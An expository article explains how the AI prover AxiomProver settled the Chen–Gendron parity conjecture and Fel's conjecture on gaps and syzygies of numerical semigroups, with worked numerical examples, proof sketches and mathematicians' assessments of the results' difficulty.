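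The parity rule holds for both a = 2 and a = 3. Since (11² − 1)/8 = 15 is odd, the total should be odd for the even number 2 and even for the odd number 3. For a = 2, Eisenstein's sum is 0 and three remainders (6, 8 and 10) exceed 5.5, so the total is 0 + 3 = 3. For a = 3, Eisenstein's sum is 2 and two remainders exceed 5.5, so the total is 2 + 2 = 4.

Repeating the calculation for the other values of a shows the mechanism more clearly than a single case does.

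| a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F₁₁(a) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 15 |

The differences between neighbouring entries are the counts N₁₁(1), N₁₁(2) and so on, which are 3, 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, 3, 0. They match the counts Chen and Gendron listed. The entries alternate between even and odd up to a = 10, so every difference up to that point is odd.

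For k = 7, where (k² − 1)/8 = 6 is even, the values of F₇(a) for a from 1 to 6 are 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6. All are even, and consecutive values differ by 2, 0, 2, 0, 2. The same pattern holds for composite k. For k = 15 and n = 7, the sums are F₁₅(7) = 12 and F₁₅(8) = 16, and their difference is 4, the count in Chen and Gendron's list.

### Where the common factors matter

The identity Nₖ(n) = Fₖ(n + 1) − Fₖ(n) holds for every positive n, because its proof never divides by n or n + 1 modulo k. The problem given to AxiomProver included the two hypotheses about common factors, but AxiomProver did not use them in its formal proof of the identity, which is the part of the argument that Lean checked.

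The proof applies the parity rule once to n and once to n + 1, so neither may share a factor with k. In the table for k = 11, the alternation breaks at a = 11, where a and the sum, 15, are both odd. N₁₁(10) is therefore 0 instead of an odd number.

For k = 9 and n = 2, n is coprime to k, but n + 1 = 3 divides k. The identity still holds, with F₉(2) = 2, F₉(3) = 3 and N₉(2) = 1. The only admissible pair is (2, 4). The predicted parity is wrong, because ⌊10/4⌋ = 2 is even while N₉(2) = 1 is odd. The multiples 3, 6, 9 and 12 of n + 1 differ from the nearest multiples of 9 by 3, −3, 0 and 3. The absolute values of these differences add up to 9, whereas the proof requires them to be 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, which add up to 10.

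The hypotheses guarantee that the two parities match, but they also match in some cases excluded for having a common factor. For k = 7 and n = 6, for example, the count is 0 and ⌊8/4⌋ = 2, so both are even.

### The connection that had been missed

The missing step was the connection between ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋ and the Jacobi symbol (2/k). Chen and Gendron twice came very close to finding it.

The first time was in their proof for n = 1, which counts the ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋ whole numbers b from (k + 1)/4 to (k − 1)/2. Gauss's rule for a = 2 gives the same list. The multiples 2, 4, …, k − 1 are smaller than k, so they are their own remainders, and 2b exceeds k/2 exactly when b is at least (k + 1)/4. The count for n = 1 is therefore the textbook calculation of (2/k). In the notation of the proof, Fₖ(1) = 0 and Nₖ(1) = Fₖ(2).

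The second time was in Chen and Gendron's formula for the spin parity on the sphere, which they derived by assuming the conjecture. They sort the prime factors of k into those congruent to ±1 modulo 8 and those congruent to ±3, and observe that the number of factors of the second kind, counted with repetition, has the same parity as ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋. For k = 45 = 3 × 3 × 5, there are three such factors and the floor is 11, so both are odd. This is the rule for computing (2/k) from the prime factors of k, though they don't name it. But they used it after applying the conjecture, to pass from prime k to composite k in the geometry, and not to study the count itself.

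The geometry gives little reason to think of squares modulo k. The count comes from the dimension of a space of functions on the cover, and n is a ratio of two orders of the k-differential. The most natural Jacobi symbol to try, (n/k), gives the wrong answer. For k = 11, the counts for n = 2 and n = 3 are both 1, although 3 is a square modulo 11 and 2 is not. The relevant symbol has 2 on top. This 2 is not part of the problem's data but comes from the condition that b₁ and b₂ be less than k/2.

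Knowing that (2/k) is involved makes the search much narrower. To apply Gauss's rule, one multiplies the numbers below k/2 by a fixed number and checks which side of k/2 the remainders fall on, and the conjecture treats b₁ and nb₁ in almost the same way. The remaining condition is on b₁ + b₂. Since b₁ + nb₁ = (n + 1)b₁, this condition involves multiplication by n + 1, and comparing it with multiplication by n leads to the difference of two sums. The Jacobi symbol is therefore more important for finding the proof than for writing it down, since the direct calculation of the parity doesn't use it.

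The finished proof uses only material from a first course in number theory. It is also short, which suggests that the conjecture stayed open for five years partly because few number theorists had worked on it. Chen and Gendron stated it in the appendix of a 70-page geometry paper, where a specialist in Jacobi symbols would be unlikely to look.

No second proof seems to have appeared by December 2026, and no later work appears to use the result. Apisa and Aygun, whose classification of the components of strata came out two months after AxiomProver's proof, do not cite it. Their invariant doesn't require the dimension of the space of functions on the cover.

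## Fel's conjecture: what the gaps of a numerical semigroup determine

The amounts payable with coins worth 3 and 5 form the numerical semigroup ⟨3, 5⟩. Its generators are 3 and 5, and its gaps, the amounts that cannot be paid, are 1, 2, 4 and 7. In 1884 J. J. Sylvester posed the problem of using the generators to find the largest gap. For two generators a and b without a common factor, the largest gap is ab − a − b, which here is 15 − 3 − 5 = 7. There is no such simple rule for three or more generators. *An Algebraic Proof for the Identities for Degree of Syzygies* (Kumar and Martino, 2018) cites a 1990 result of Frank Curtis that no polynomial in the generators gives the largest gap.

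Fel's conjecture relates all the gaps of a numerical semigroup, taken together, to its syzygies, which are algebraic relations between different ways of writing the same number as a sum of the semigroup's generators. It isn't a formula for the largest gap.

### Power sums of the gaps

For r = 0, 1, 2, …, let Gᵣ be the sum of the r-th powers of the gaps. For ⟨3, 5⟩, G₀ = 4 because each gap contributes 1. The next three sums are G₁ = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 = 14, G₂ = 1 + 4 + 16 + 49 = 70 and G₃ = 416.

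These sums contain the same information as the gaps, because the first N power sums of N numbers determine the numbers. They are often easier to handle than the gaps. For two generators a and b, for example, G₀ = (a − 1)(b − 1)/2 and G₁ = (a − 1)(b − 1)(2ab − a − b − 1)/12. With a = 3 and b = 5, these formulas again give 4 and 14.

### The Hilbert series

The Hilbert series of a semigroup is the power series with one term zˢ for each payable amount s. For ⟨3, 5⟩ it begins

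H(z) = 1 + z³ + z⁵ + z⁶ + z⁸ + z⁹ + z¹⁰ + …

The variable z is a placeholder, and only the exponents matter. The series is infinite, but it equals a polynomial divided by (1 − z³)(1 − z⁵).

To find that polynomial, start with 1/((1 − z³)(1 − z⁵)), which is the product of 1 + z³ + z⁶ + … and 1 + z⁵ + z¹⁰ + …. In this product the coefficient of zⁿ is the number of ways to pay n. The Hilbert series needs a coefficient of 1 whenever there is at least one way, so the extra ways have to go. The first amount with two payments is 15, which is five 3s or three 5s. Every other repetition comes from exchanging five 3s for three 5s, and multiplying by 1 − z¹⁵ removes them all. So

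H(z) = (1 − z¹⁵)/((1 − z³)(1 − z⁵)).

In general the denominator has one factor 1 − zᵈ for each generator d, and the numerator is a polynomial Q(z). The highest exponent in Q is always the largest gap plus the sum of the generators. For ⟨3, 5⟩ this is 7 + 8 = 15. Q therefore determines the largest gap, so there is little hope of a simple general formula for Q.

### What a syzygy is

With two generators there is only one basic exchange of coins, but with three the exchanges depend on one another. For example, coins worth 3, 5 and 7 have gaps 1, 2 and 4. If the variables x, y and w represent these coins, a monomial represents a payment, so x²y means two 3s and one 5, which make 11.

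Three basic exchanges generate all the others:

- y² = xw, because 5 + 5 = 3 + 7 = 10
- yw = x⁴, because 5 + 7 = 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12
- w² = x³y, because 7 + 7 = 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 14

Let r₁ = y² − xw, r₂ = yw − x⁴ and r₃ = w² − x³y. These are the syzygies of the first kind. Multiplying out shows that they satisfy two relations of their own:

- w·r₁ − y·r₂ + x·r₃ = 0
- x³·r₁ − w·r₂ + y·r₃ = 0

These relations between relations are the syzygies of the second kind. The degree of a syzygy is the amount of money in each of its terms. The terms of the first relation between r₁, r₂ and r₃ are worth 7 + 10, 5 + 12 and 3 + 14, so its degree is 17. The second relation has degree 19.

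The five degrees are the exponents in the numerator:

Q(z) = 1 − z¹⁰ − z¹² − z¹⁴ + z¹⁷ + z¹⁹.

The amount 17 shows where the signs come from. There are three ways to pay it: 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 5, 5 + 5 + 7 and 3 + 7 + 7. The terms −z¹⁰, −z¹² and −z¹⁴ each subtract one way, which leaves none, but one should remain because 17 is payable. They subtract one too many because the three exchanges are not independent at 17, and the term +z¹⁷ adds it back.

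With more generators, there can also be relations between the second-kind syzygies, and so on. David Hilbert proved in 1890 that this chain of relations always ends. For a numerical semigroup with m generators, it ends after m − 1 steps. The signs in Q alternate from one kind of syzygy to the next.

### Alternating sums and the numbers Kₚ

Leonid Fel, of the Technion in Haifa, studied the power sums of these degrees. Let Cₙ be the sum of the n-th powers of the first-kind degrees, minus the sum for the second kind, plus the sum for the third kind, and so on. For ⟨3, 5⟩, Cₙ = 15ⁿ. For ⟨3, 5, 7⟩,

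Cₙ = 10ⁿ + 12ⁿ + 14ⁿ − 17ⁿ − 19ⁿ.

This gives C₀ = 3 − 2 = 1, C₁ = 36 − 36 = 0 and C₂ = 440 − 650 = −210, which is −2 × 3 × 5 × 7. Fel (2009) proved in *New Identities for Degrees of Syzygies in Numerical Semigroups* that this pattern holds for every numerical semigroup. For m generators, C₁ through Cₘ₋₂ are all 0, and Cₘ₋₁ is (m − 1)! times the product of the generators, with a minus sign if m is odd. These identities hold even though nobody has a general formula for the degrees themselves.

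Fel derived the identities from Sylvester's theory of partitions, but Kumar and Martino found a shorter argument. The payable amounts and the gaps together make up all the whole numbers from 0, so H(z) = 1/(1 − z) − Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the sum of zᵍ over the gaps g. Multiplying by the denominator of H gives

Q(z) = (1 − z^d₁)(1 − z^d₂)…(1 − z^dₘ) × (1/(1 − z) − Φ(z)).

Each of the m factors vanishes at z = 1, and the fraction 1/(1 − z) cancels one of these zeros. So Q has a zero of order m − 1 at z = 1, and its first m − 2 derivatives vanish there. The first derivative there is −C₁, so C₁ = 0 if m is at least 3. The later derivatives give the other identities in turn.

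For n ≥ m the sums Cₙ depend on the gaps. Fel removed a common factor from them and defined Kₚ by

Cₘ₊ₚ = (−1)ᵐ × ((m + p)!/p!) × d₁d₂…dₘ × Kₚ, for p = 0, 1, 2, ….

For ⟨3, 5, 7⟩, C₃ = 5,472 − 11,772 = −6,300, and dividing by −3! × 105 = −630 gives K₀ = 10. For two generators a and b, the numerator is 1 − zᵃᵇ, and the definition simplifies to Kₚ = (ab)ᵖ⁺¹/((p + 1)(p + 2)).

The formula for Q in terms of Φ already shows that the generators and the gaps determine every Kₚ. The open question was whether a single formula could express all the Kₚ directly.

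Fel wanted such a formula partly to find out how many of the sums Gᵣ are independent. There are infinitely many Kₚ but only finitely many syzygy degrees, so the Kₚ must satisfy equations among themselves. A formula for Kₚ in terms of the gaps turns these into equations between the Gᵣ. For three generators, outside a special symmetric class, K₀, K₁, K₂ and the product of the generators determine K₃. The generators, the number of gaps, the sum of the gaps and the sum of their squares therefore determine the sum of their cubes. The equations are much shorter when written with Kₚ than with Gᵣ, so Fel suspected that the Kₚ are more fundamental.

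### Exponential generating functions and the polynomials Tₙ

The other ingredient of the conjecture is a sequence of polynomials T₀, T₁, T₂, …, which are easiest to define with an exponential generating function. An ordinary generating function stores a sequence a₀, a₁, a₂, … as the coefficients of a power series. An exponential one divides the n-th term by n! first:

a₀ + a₁t + a₂t²/2! + a₃t³/3! + ….

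This form suits sequences of powers, because the series for 1, g, g², g³, … is e^(gt). The series for the gap sums G₀, G₁, G₂, … of ⟨3, 5⟩ is therefore e^t + e^(2t) + e^(4t) + e^(7t).

Multiplying the series for a sequence aₙ by the series for bₙ gives the series for a new sequence. Its second term is a₂b₀ + 2a₁b₁ + a₀b₂, and in general its p-th term is the sum, over r from 0 to p, of binomial(p, r) × aₚ₋ᵣ × bᵣ, where binomial(p, r) is the number of ways to choose r things out of p.

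Chen and colleagues define Tₙ for numbers x₁, …, xₘ by multiplying together the m series

(e^(xᵢt) − 1)/(xᵢt) = 1 + xᵢt/2 + xᵢ²t²/6 + ….

Tₙ is n! times the coefficient of tⁿ in the product. For a single number x, Tₙ = xⁿ/(n + 1), the average of sⁿ as s runs from 0 to x. For several numbers, if one picks a random point between 0 and each xᵢ, Tₙ is the average of the n-th power of the sum of these points.

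Let σₖ be the sum of the k-th powers of the xᵢ. In terms of these sums, the first polynomials are

- T₀ = 1
- T₁ = σ₁/2
- T₂ = (3σ₁² + σ₂)/12
- T₃ = σ₁(σ₁² + σ₂)/8

These formulas are the same for any number of xᵢ. T₁ is half of σ₁ because each random point lies on average halfway between 0 and xᵢ. T₂ is the square of T₁, σ₁²/4, plus the variance of the total, σ₂/12.

Fel had found these polynomials differently, by studying complete intersections, which are semigroups with especially simple syzygies. Their numerator Q is a product of m − 1 factors of the form 1 − zᵉ, so Cₙ is the sum of the n-th powers of the exponents e, minus the n-th powers of their sums in pairs, plus those of their sums in threes, and so on. For example, ⟨4, 5, 6⟩ has Q(z) = (1 − z¹⁰)(1 − z¹²) = 1 − z¹⁰ − z¹² + z²², so Cₙ = 10ⁿ + 12ⁿ − 22ⁿ.

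Fel introduced such alternating sums in a 2017 paper in *The Ramanujan Journal* and proved in *Symmetric polynomials associated with numerical semigroups* (2020) that they are always divisible by the product of the variables. Dividing by that product and a numerical factor gives Tₙ. The two definitions agree because multiplying out the factors e^(xᵢt) − 1 produces the exponential of every possible sum of the xᵢ, with alternating signs.

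### The conjecture

In the December 2020 preprint, Fel calculated K₀ to K₆ by differentiating Q repeatedly at z = 1. The method is simple, but the work grows quickly with each derivative. Differentiating zᶜ three times gives c(c − 1)(c − 2) at z = 1 instead of c³, so Fel had to separate each new Cₙ from all the earlier ones. Q also contains a product of m polynomials, one for each generator, and the general formula for the fourth derivative of this product already has 14 terms.

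Fel used the software Mathematica for K₄, K₅ and K₆, and some of the derivatives were too long to print. Beyond K₆, Fel reported "enormous technical difficulties" even with the software.

In the results, σₖ is the sum of the k-th powers of the generators, and δₖ = (σₖ − 1)/2ᵏ. Each Kₚ is the sum of two parts:

| p | Part with the gaps | Part with the generators only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | G₀ | δ₁ |
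| 1 | G₁ + (σ₁/2)G₀ | (3δ₁² + δ₂)/6 |
| 2 | G₂ + σ₁G₁ + ((3σ₁² + σ₂)/12)G₀ | δ₁(δ₁² + δ₂)/3 |
| 3 | G₃ + (3σ₁/2)G₂ + ((3σ₁² + σ₂)/4)G₁ + (σ₁(σ₁² + σ₂)/8)G₀ | (15δ₁⁴ + 30δ₁²δ₂ + 5δ₂² − 2δ₄)/60 |

In the last row, the coefficients of G₃, G₂, G₁ and G₀ are T₀, 3T₁, 3T₂ and T₃. The multipliers 1, 3, 3, 1 are the binomial coefficients for p = 3. The right-hand column contains the same polynomials with δₖ in place of σₖ. For p = 1, for example, the entry is 2T₂(δ).

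From these cases Fel conjectured that for every numerical semigroup and every p ≥ 0,

**Kₚ = Σ binomial(p, r) × Tₚ₋ᵣ(σ) × Gᵣ + (2ᵖ⁺¹/(p + 1)) × Tₚ₊₁(δ),**

where the sum runs over r from 0 to p. For p = 0, the formula says that K₀ is the number of gaps plus half of σ₁ − 1. For ⟨3, 5, 7⟩ this is 3 + 7 = 10, the value found from the syzygy degrees.

The last term can be simplified. In every term of Tₙ, the subscripts of the σ's add up to n, counting repetitions, as they do for σ₁² and σ₂ in T₂. The divisors 2ᵏ in the δₖ therefore combine to 2ᵖ⁺¹ and cancel the factor in front, leaving 1/(p + 1) times Tₚ₊₁ evaluated at σ₁ − 1, σ₂ − 1 and so on.

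The formula is more surprising than the algebra suggests, because the variables in Tₙ are now the generators of an arbitrary semigroup. In the work on complete intersections, they were the syzygy degrees e of a special class of semigroups. Each of the seven known cases was proved for every semigroup, but nothing in the calculation explained why the pattern should continue to K₇. The general formula was still a conjecture when the paper appeared in a Springer proceedings volume in 2022.

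Two formulas in the paper by Chen and colleagues differ from Fel's because of misprints. Definition 1.2 reverses every sign in Cₙ. It would give Cₙ = −15ⁿ for ⟨3, 5⟩, but their worked example correctly has 15ⁿ. Their list of examples also gives the coefficient of G₁ in K₃ as (3σ₁² + σ₂)/12. The denominator should be 4, because the coefficient must equal 3T₂. The proof of the conjecture relies on neither formula.

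### Two companion conjectures and Ramanujan's series

Fel had also made two conjectures about Tₙ alone in the October 2020 preprint on the polynomials. One concerns the number of ways to pay an amount s, which is roughly a polynomial in s. With coins worth 3, 5 and 7, that polynomial is s²/210 + s/14 + 74/315. At s = 100 it gives about 54.997, and the actual number is 55. The difference comes from terms that repeat as s grows.

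The coefficients of this polynomial involve a sequence f₀, f₁, f₂, … that closely resembles T₀, T₁, T₂, …. For example, f₂ = (3σ₁² − σ₂)/12, which is T₂ with the sign of σ₂ reversed. Fel conjectured that reversing the signs of σ₂ and all later σ's turns Tₙ into fₙ for every n.

The other conjecture was that the even-numbered polynomials, together with T₁, determine the odd-numbered ones. The first cases are

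- T₃/T₁³ = 3T₂/T₁² − 2
- T₅/T₁⁵ = 5T₄/T₁⁴ − 20T₂/T₁² + 16

The total of the random points is distributed symmetrically around its average T₁, so the average cube of its deviation from T₁ is zero. Expanding the cube gives T₃ − 3T₁T₂ + 2T₁³ = 0, and dividing by T₁³ gives the first identity. The constants 2, 16 and, in the next case, 272 are tangent numbers, which count the arrangements of 1, 2, …, n that alternately rise and fall.

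Amdeberhan, Fel and Ono (2025), in *Quasimodular forms arising from Jacobi's theta function and special symmetric polynomials*, proved both conjectures. They also connected Tₙ with some series in Srinivasa Ramanujan's "lost notebook". The first nontrivial one is

U₂(q) = (1³ − 3³q + 5³q³ − 7³q⁶ + …)/(1 − 3q + 5q³ − 7q⁶ + …),

and the later ones, U₄, U₆ and so on, have fifth, seventh and higher odd powers in the numerator. Ramanujan noticed that U₂ equals the Eisenstein series E₂ = 1 − 24(q + 3q² + 4q³ + …), whose coefficients 1, 3, 4, … are sums of divisors. The later U's are polynomials in E₂, E₄ and E₆. Number theorists call such series quasimodular forms. As functions they change in a controlled way under a large group of substitutions.

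From Ramanujan's series and θ = 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …, Amdeberhan and colleagues built a new sequence Yₙ. Its terms include

- Y₂ = (3θ⁴ + E₂)/12
- Y₃ = (θ⁶ + θ²E₂)/8

Replacing θ² by σ₁ and E₂ by σ₂ gives T₂ and T₃. The correspondence holds for every n, with E₄ replaced by σ₄, E₆ by σ₆ and so on.

It has a fairly simple source. Each factor in the definition of Tₙ can be rearranged as

(e^(xt) − 1)/(xt) = e^(xt/2) × sinh(xt/2)/(xt/2),

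where sinh u = (eᵘ − e⁻ᵘ)/2. The function sinh(u)/u also appears in the generating function of Ramanujan's series. It is unchanged when u becomes −u, so only even powers of x come from it. That is why σ₃, σ₅ and the other odd power sums after σ₁ never appear in Tₙ.

The same rearrangement gives a short proof of the conjecture about fₙ without quasimodular forms. The logarithm of the product for Tₙ is σ₁t/2 plus terms with σ₂, σ₄, σ₆ and so on. Reversing the signs of these even power sums replaces each factor sinh(xt/2)/(xt/2) with its reciprocal, which gives the generating function of fₙ. The link with Ramanujan mainly shows that the polynomials arise naturally in another part of number theory.

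Neither companion conjecture involves gaps or syzygies, so proving them did not settle the formula for Kₚ. Amdeberhan and colleagues still listed the formula as open in July 2025. Soon afterwards, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Ken Ono took leave from the University of Virginia and moved to Silicon Valley to work for Axiom Math; his CV dates the position to December 2025. Axiom's mathematicians then chose Fel's conjecture for AxiomProver, partly because of the renewed interest in Tₙ.

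## How Fel's conjecture was proved

Fel's formula for Kₚ contains binomial coefficients, the polynomials Tₙ at two different sets of values and the odd-looking quantities δₖ. All of these come from comparing coefficients in one equation between power series. The starting point is the familiar relation between the gaps and the payable amounts:

Φ(z) + H(z) = 1/(1 − z),

where Φ(z) is the sum of zᵍ over the gaps g and H(z) is the Hilbert series. AxiomProver's proof replaces z by eᵗ in this relation. Chen and colleagues need only seven short lemmas to write the argument out.

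### What happens when z becomes eᵗ

Substituting z = e^t turns z^c into e^(ct) = 1 + ct + c²t²/2! + …, so a polynomial that records numbers as exponents becomes the exponential generating function of their power sums. For ⟨3, 5⟩, the gap polynomial z + z² + z⁴ + z⁷ becomes e^t + e^(2t) + e^(4t) + e^(7t), the series for the gap sums.

The Hilbert series needs some care. It has infinitely many terms, and each of them would contribute 1 to the constant term of the new series. So one first multiplies the relation by the denominator of H, which is P(z) = (1 − z^d₁)(1 − z^d₂)…(1 − z^dₘ). Since H = Q/P, this gives

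Q(z) = P(z)/(1 − z) − P(z)Φ(z).

Because 1 − z divides P(z), every term is now a polynomial and the substitution is valid. The proof treats the series as lists of coefficients and doesn't use convergence or continuity, although the news article *Axiom.AI Just Solved a Math Problem No Human Could Crack* (Harvey, 2026) describes the method as turning discrete patterns into smoother continuous functions.

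Each part of the equation becomes a series in t. The terms of Q have the syzygy degrees as exponents and alternating signs, so 1 − Q(eᵗ) is C₀ + C₁t + C₂t²/2! + …. The gap polynomial Φ(eᵗ) is G₀ + G₁t + G₂t²/2! + ….

For the denominator, write each factor 1 − e^(dt) as −dt times (e^(dt) − 1)/(dt). Let D be the product of the generators. Multiplying the m factors gives

P(eᵗ) = (−1)ᵐ · D · tᵐ · A(t),

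where A(t) is the product of the series (e^(dt) − 1)/(dt) over all generators d. This is the product that defines the polynomials Tₙ, so A(t) = T₀(σ) + T₁(σ)t + T₂(σ)t²/2! + ….

The remaining term is P(z)/(1 − z). Dividing by 1 − eᵗ changes the sign and lowers the power of t by one:

P(eᵗ)/(1 − eᵗ) = (−1)ᵐ⁺¹ · D · tᵐ⁻¹ · B(t), with B(t) = t·A(t)/(eᵗ − 1).

### Where δ comes from

The series A and B differ by the factor (eᵗ − 1)/t, which is the series for the single number 1. Appending the number 1 to a list raises every power sum of the list by 1 and multiplies its series A by (eᵗ − 1)/t. Dividing by that factor should therefore lower every power sum by 1.

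The generators usually don't include a 1 that we could remove, but logarithms show that the rule still holds. Write

log((eᵘ − 1)/u) = L₁u + L₂u² + L₃u³ + …,

which begins u/2 + u²/24. Adding these logarithms for u = d₁t, d₂t and so on gives log A(t) = L₁σ₁t + L₂σ₂t² + L₃σ₃t³ + …. Subtracting log((eᵗ − 1)/t) replaces each σₖ by σₖ − 1. Amdeberhan and colleagues had used the same kind of expansion in 2025 to prove one of Fel's other conjectures about Tₙ. Chen and colleagues instead introduce fictitious numbers whose power sums are σₖ − 1.

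So the coefficient of tⁿ in B(t), multiplied by n!, is Tₙ evaluated at σ₁ − 1, σ₂ − 1 and so on. Because δₖ is (σₖ − 1)/2ᵏ, this value equals 2ⁿTₙ(δ). The −1 in Fel's δₖ comes from the right-hand side of the original relation. The fraction 1/(1 − z) is the Hilbert series of the whole numbers, the semigroup generated by 1.

### Comparing coefficients

Putting the pieces together gives

1 − Q(eᵗ) = 1 + (−1)ᵐ · D · tᵐ⁻¹ · (B(t) + t·A(t)·Φ(eᵗ)).

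Now compare the coefficients of tᵐ⁺ᵖ. On the left the coefficient is Cₘ₊ₚ/(m + p)!, which by the definition of Kₚ equals (−1)ᵐ · D · Kₚ/p!. The factor (−1)ᵐ · D also appears on the right and cancels. Multiplying what is left by p! shows that Kₚ is the sum of two numbers:

- p! times the coefficient of tᵖ⁺¹ in B(t), which is 2ᵖ⁺¹Tₚ₊₁(δ)/(p + 1)
- p! times the coefficient of tᵖ in A(t)·Φ(eᵗ), which is the sum of binomial(p, r) × Tₚ₋ᵣ(σ) × Gᵣ for r from 0 to p, by the multiplication rule for exponential generating functions

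This is Fel's formula for every p. The lower coefficients give Fel's earlier identities for C₀ to Cₘ₋₁, because the right-hand side has no terms in t, t², …, tᵐ⁻² and B(t) has constant term 1.

The argument doesn't use the fact that the sum of two payable amounts is payable. It works for any finite set of "gaps" and any positive generators, as long as Q is defined by the polynomial equation above. Take the generators 3 and 5 with the set {1, 6}, which isn't the gap set of any semigroup, because 6 = 3 + 3 would be missing while 3 is not. Then 1 − Q = −z² − z⁴ + z⁵ + z⁶ + z⁷ − z¹¹ + z¹⁴, so C₂ = −4 − 16 + 25 + 36 + 49 − 121 + 196 = 165 and K₀ = 165/(2 × 15) = 5.5. Fel's formula also gives 2 + 3.5 = 5.5. When the gaps do come from a semigroup, the exponents in Q are the degrees of syzygies.

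### Checking the formula with numbers

Dividing out the common factors leaves a compact version of the whole theorem:

1 + K₀t + K₁t² + K₂t³/2! + K₃t⁴/3! + … = B(t) + t·A(t)·Φ(eᵗ).

The semigroup ⟨3, 5⟩ has 1 − Q(z) = z¹⁵, so the left-hand side is (e^(15t) − 1)/(15t). The series A(t) on the right-hand side begins 1 + 4t + 113t²/12, and the first coefficients are as follows.

| Power of t | From B(t) | From t·A(t)·Φ(eᵗ) | Sum | From (e^(15t) − 1)/(15t) |
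|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| t | 3.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 15/2 = 7.5 |
| t² | 7.5 | 30 | 37.5 | 15²/6 = 37.5 |
| t³ | 11.958… | 128.666… | 140.625 | 15³/24 = 140.625 |

The t² row gives K₁ = 30 + 7.5 = 37.5. In Fel's formula, the 30 is the sum of G₁ = 14 and (σ₁/2)G₀ = 4 × 4 = 16.

The semigroup ⟨4, 5, 6⟩ has gaps 1, 2, 3 and 7, and Cₙ = 10ⁿ + 12ⁿ − 22ⁿ. Since C₃ = −7,920, K₀ = 7,920/(6 × 120) = 11. The formula adds the number of gaps, 4, to (15 − 1)/2 = 7, which also gives 11. For K₁, the syzygy degrees give 203,520/2,880 = 70⅔, and the formula gives 13 + 30 + 27⅔ = 70⅔.

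K₀ is also the average of 10 and 12, the two first-kind syzygy degrees, because ⟨4, 5, 6⟩ is a complete intersection with Q(z) = (1 − z¹⁰)(1 − z¹²). When z = eᵗ, a factor 1 − zˣ produces the series (eˣᵗ − 1)/(xt), whether it is in the numerator or the denominator of H. In complete intersections the numerator consists entirely of such factors, so Fel first encountered Tₙ evaluated at syzygy degrees. The denominator consists of such factors for every semigroup, so the general formula contains the same polynomials evaluated at the generators.

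The formula saves more work when the syzygies are complicated. Chen and colleagues also work out the example ⟨5, 6, 8, 9⟩, whose gaps are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. It has 17 syzygy degrees, counting repetitions. Adding and subtracting their fourth powers gives C₄ = 959,040, and dividing by 4! × 2,160 gives K₀ = 18.5. The formula gives the same value from the gaps and generators alone, as 5 + (28 − 1)/2 = 18.5.

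### Why Fel's calculation was so much longer

Fel started from the same relation but took derivatives at z = 1. This produces falling products such as c(c − 1)(c − 2) = c³ − 3c² + 2c, whereas differentiating e^(ct) three times at t = 0 gives c³. The coefficients 1, −3 and 2 are Stirling numbers of the first kind, which convert falling products into ordinary powers.

For ⟨4, 5, 6⟩ the falling products are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720, 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 and 22 × 21 × 20 = 9,240. Their signed sum is 720 + 1,320 − 9,240 = −7,200. Adding 3C₂ = −720 and subtracting 2C₁ = 0 gives C₃ = −7,920. Fel organised these corrections as a triangular system of equations.

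Fel's handling of the zeros of Q at z = 1 caused a second complication. Fel factored out (1 − z)ᵐ⁻¹ and differentiated what was left. After division by D, the first derivative is G₀ + (σ₁ − m)/2, which contains the number of generators m. The Stirling correction adds (m − 1)/2, which cancels the m and leaves K₀ = G₀ + (σ₁ − 1)/2. The second derivative contains σ₂ − 6σ₁ + 5m, and again every m has to cancel before K₁ appears.

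The new proof factors out powers of t instead of powers of 1 − z. The number m then affects only a sign and an exponent, and there are no falling products to convert. Fel's derivatives and the coefficients of the series in t contain the same information, but the pattern in Kₚ is visible only in the series.

The general formula also supports two conclusions that Fel had drawn by assuming it was true. One is that every Kₚ is positive. This follows because B(t) contains the quotient (e^(dt) − 1)/(eᵗ − 1) for one of the generators d, which equals 1 + eᵗ + e²ᵗ + … + e^((d − 1)t). All the coefficients of this sum are positive, as are those of the other factors. The result isn't obvious from the polynomials, since T₄ contains the negative term −2σ₄/240.

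It also follows that Fel's equations between the Kₚ become equations between the gap sums. For four generators and 17 syzygy degrees, Fel's equation involves K₀ to K₁₄, well beyond the seven cases Fel had calculated.

### How hard was the problem?

In their 2007 paper *Power Sums Related to Semigroups S(d₁, d₂, d₃)*, Fel and Rubinstein had already substituted z = eᵗ into the same relation for three generators, following an approach Ö. J. Rödseth had used for two generators in 1994. They wanted formulas for the gap sums, so they kept Φ on one side and divided Q(eᵗ) by all three factors of the denominator. That required knowing Q in advance and led to triple sums of Bernoulli numbers. The proof of the conjecture instead multiplies by the denominator and solves for Q, which leaves a single division, by eᵗ − 1.

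The series A(t) was nearly available too. In July 2025, Amdeberhan and colleagues, including Fel, described Tₙ using the series (eᶻ − 1)/z, with one factor for each variable. Fel had therefore worked with both main ingredients before AxiomProver combined them. This suggests that a specialist could have found the proof, although knowing the ingredients was not enough to make the combination obvious.

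In Nguyễn's discussion among Lean users, Thomas Browning called the result "slightly overhyped". Browning found six citations of Fel's 2020 preprint, five in papers by Fel alone and one in Axiom's paper. Timothy Chow also saw no clear sign that anyone except Fel had worked on the conjecture before Axiom. The claim in Harvey's headline that no human could solve the conjecture therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

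But Chow also warned against calling a problem easy just because somebody has found a short solution, and thought there was too little evidence to call this one either hard or easy. Kevin Buzzard suggested that anyone who infers from the short proof that the conjecture was easy should try to prove it without looking at the proof. He added that, however hard the conjecture was, a machine had answered a question that people didn't seem to know the answer to.

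Adam Topaz first objected to Axiom's description of the result as "theory-building" mathematics while looking at the wrong Lean files, those for the Chen–Gendron conjecture. The files for Fel's conjecture are less elementary because they rely on Mathlib's material on Bernoulli numbers, and Topaz then called the proof "pretty impressive" for an AI system. The objection to the "theory-building" label still seems right. Chow and Buzzard shared it, and Buzzard said that AxiomProver had solved a problem so that Fel could build a theory.

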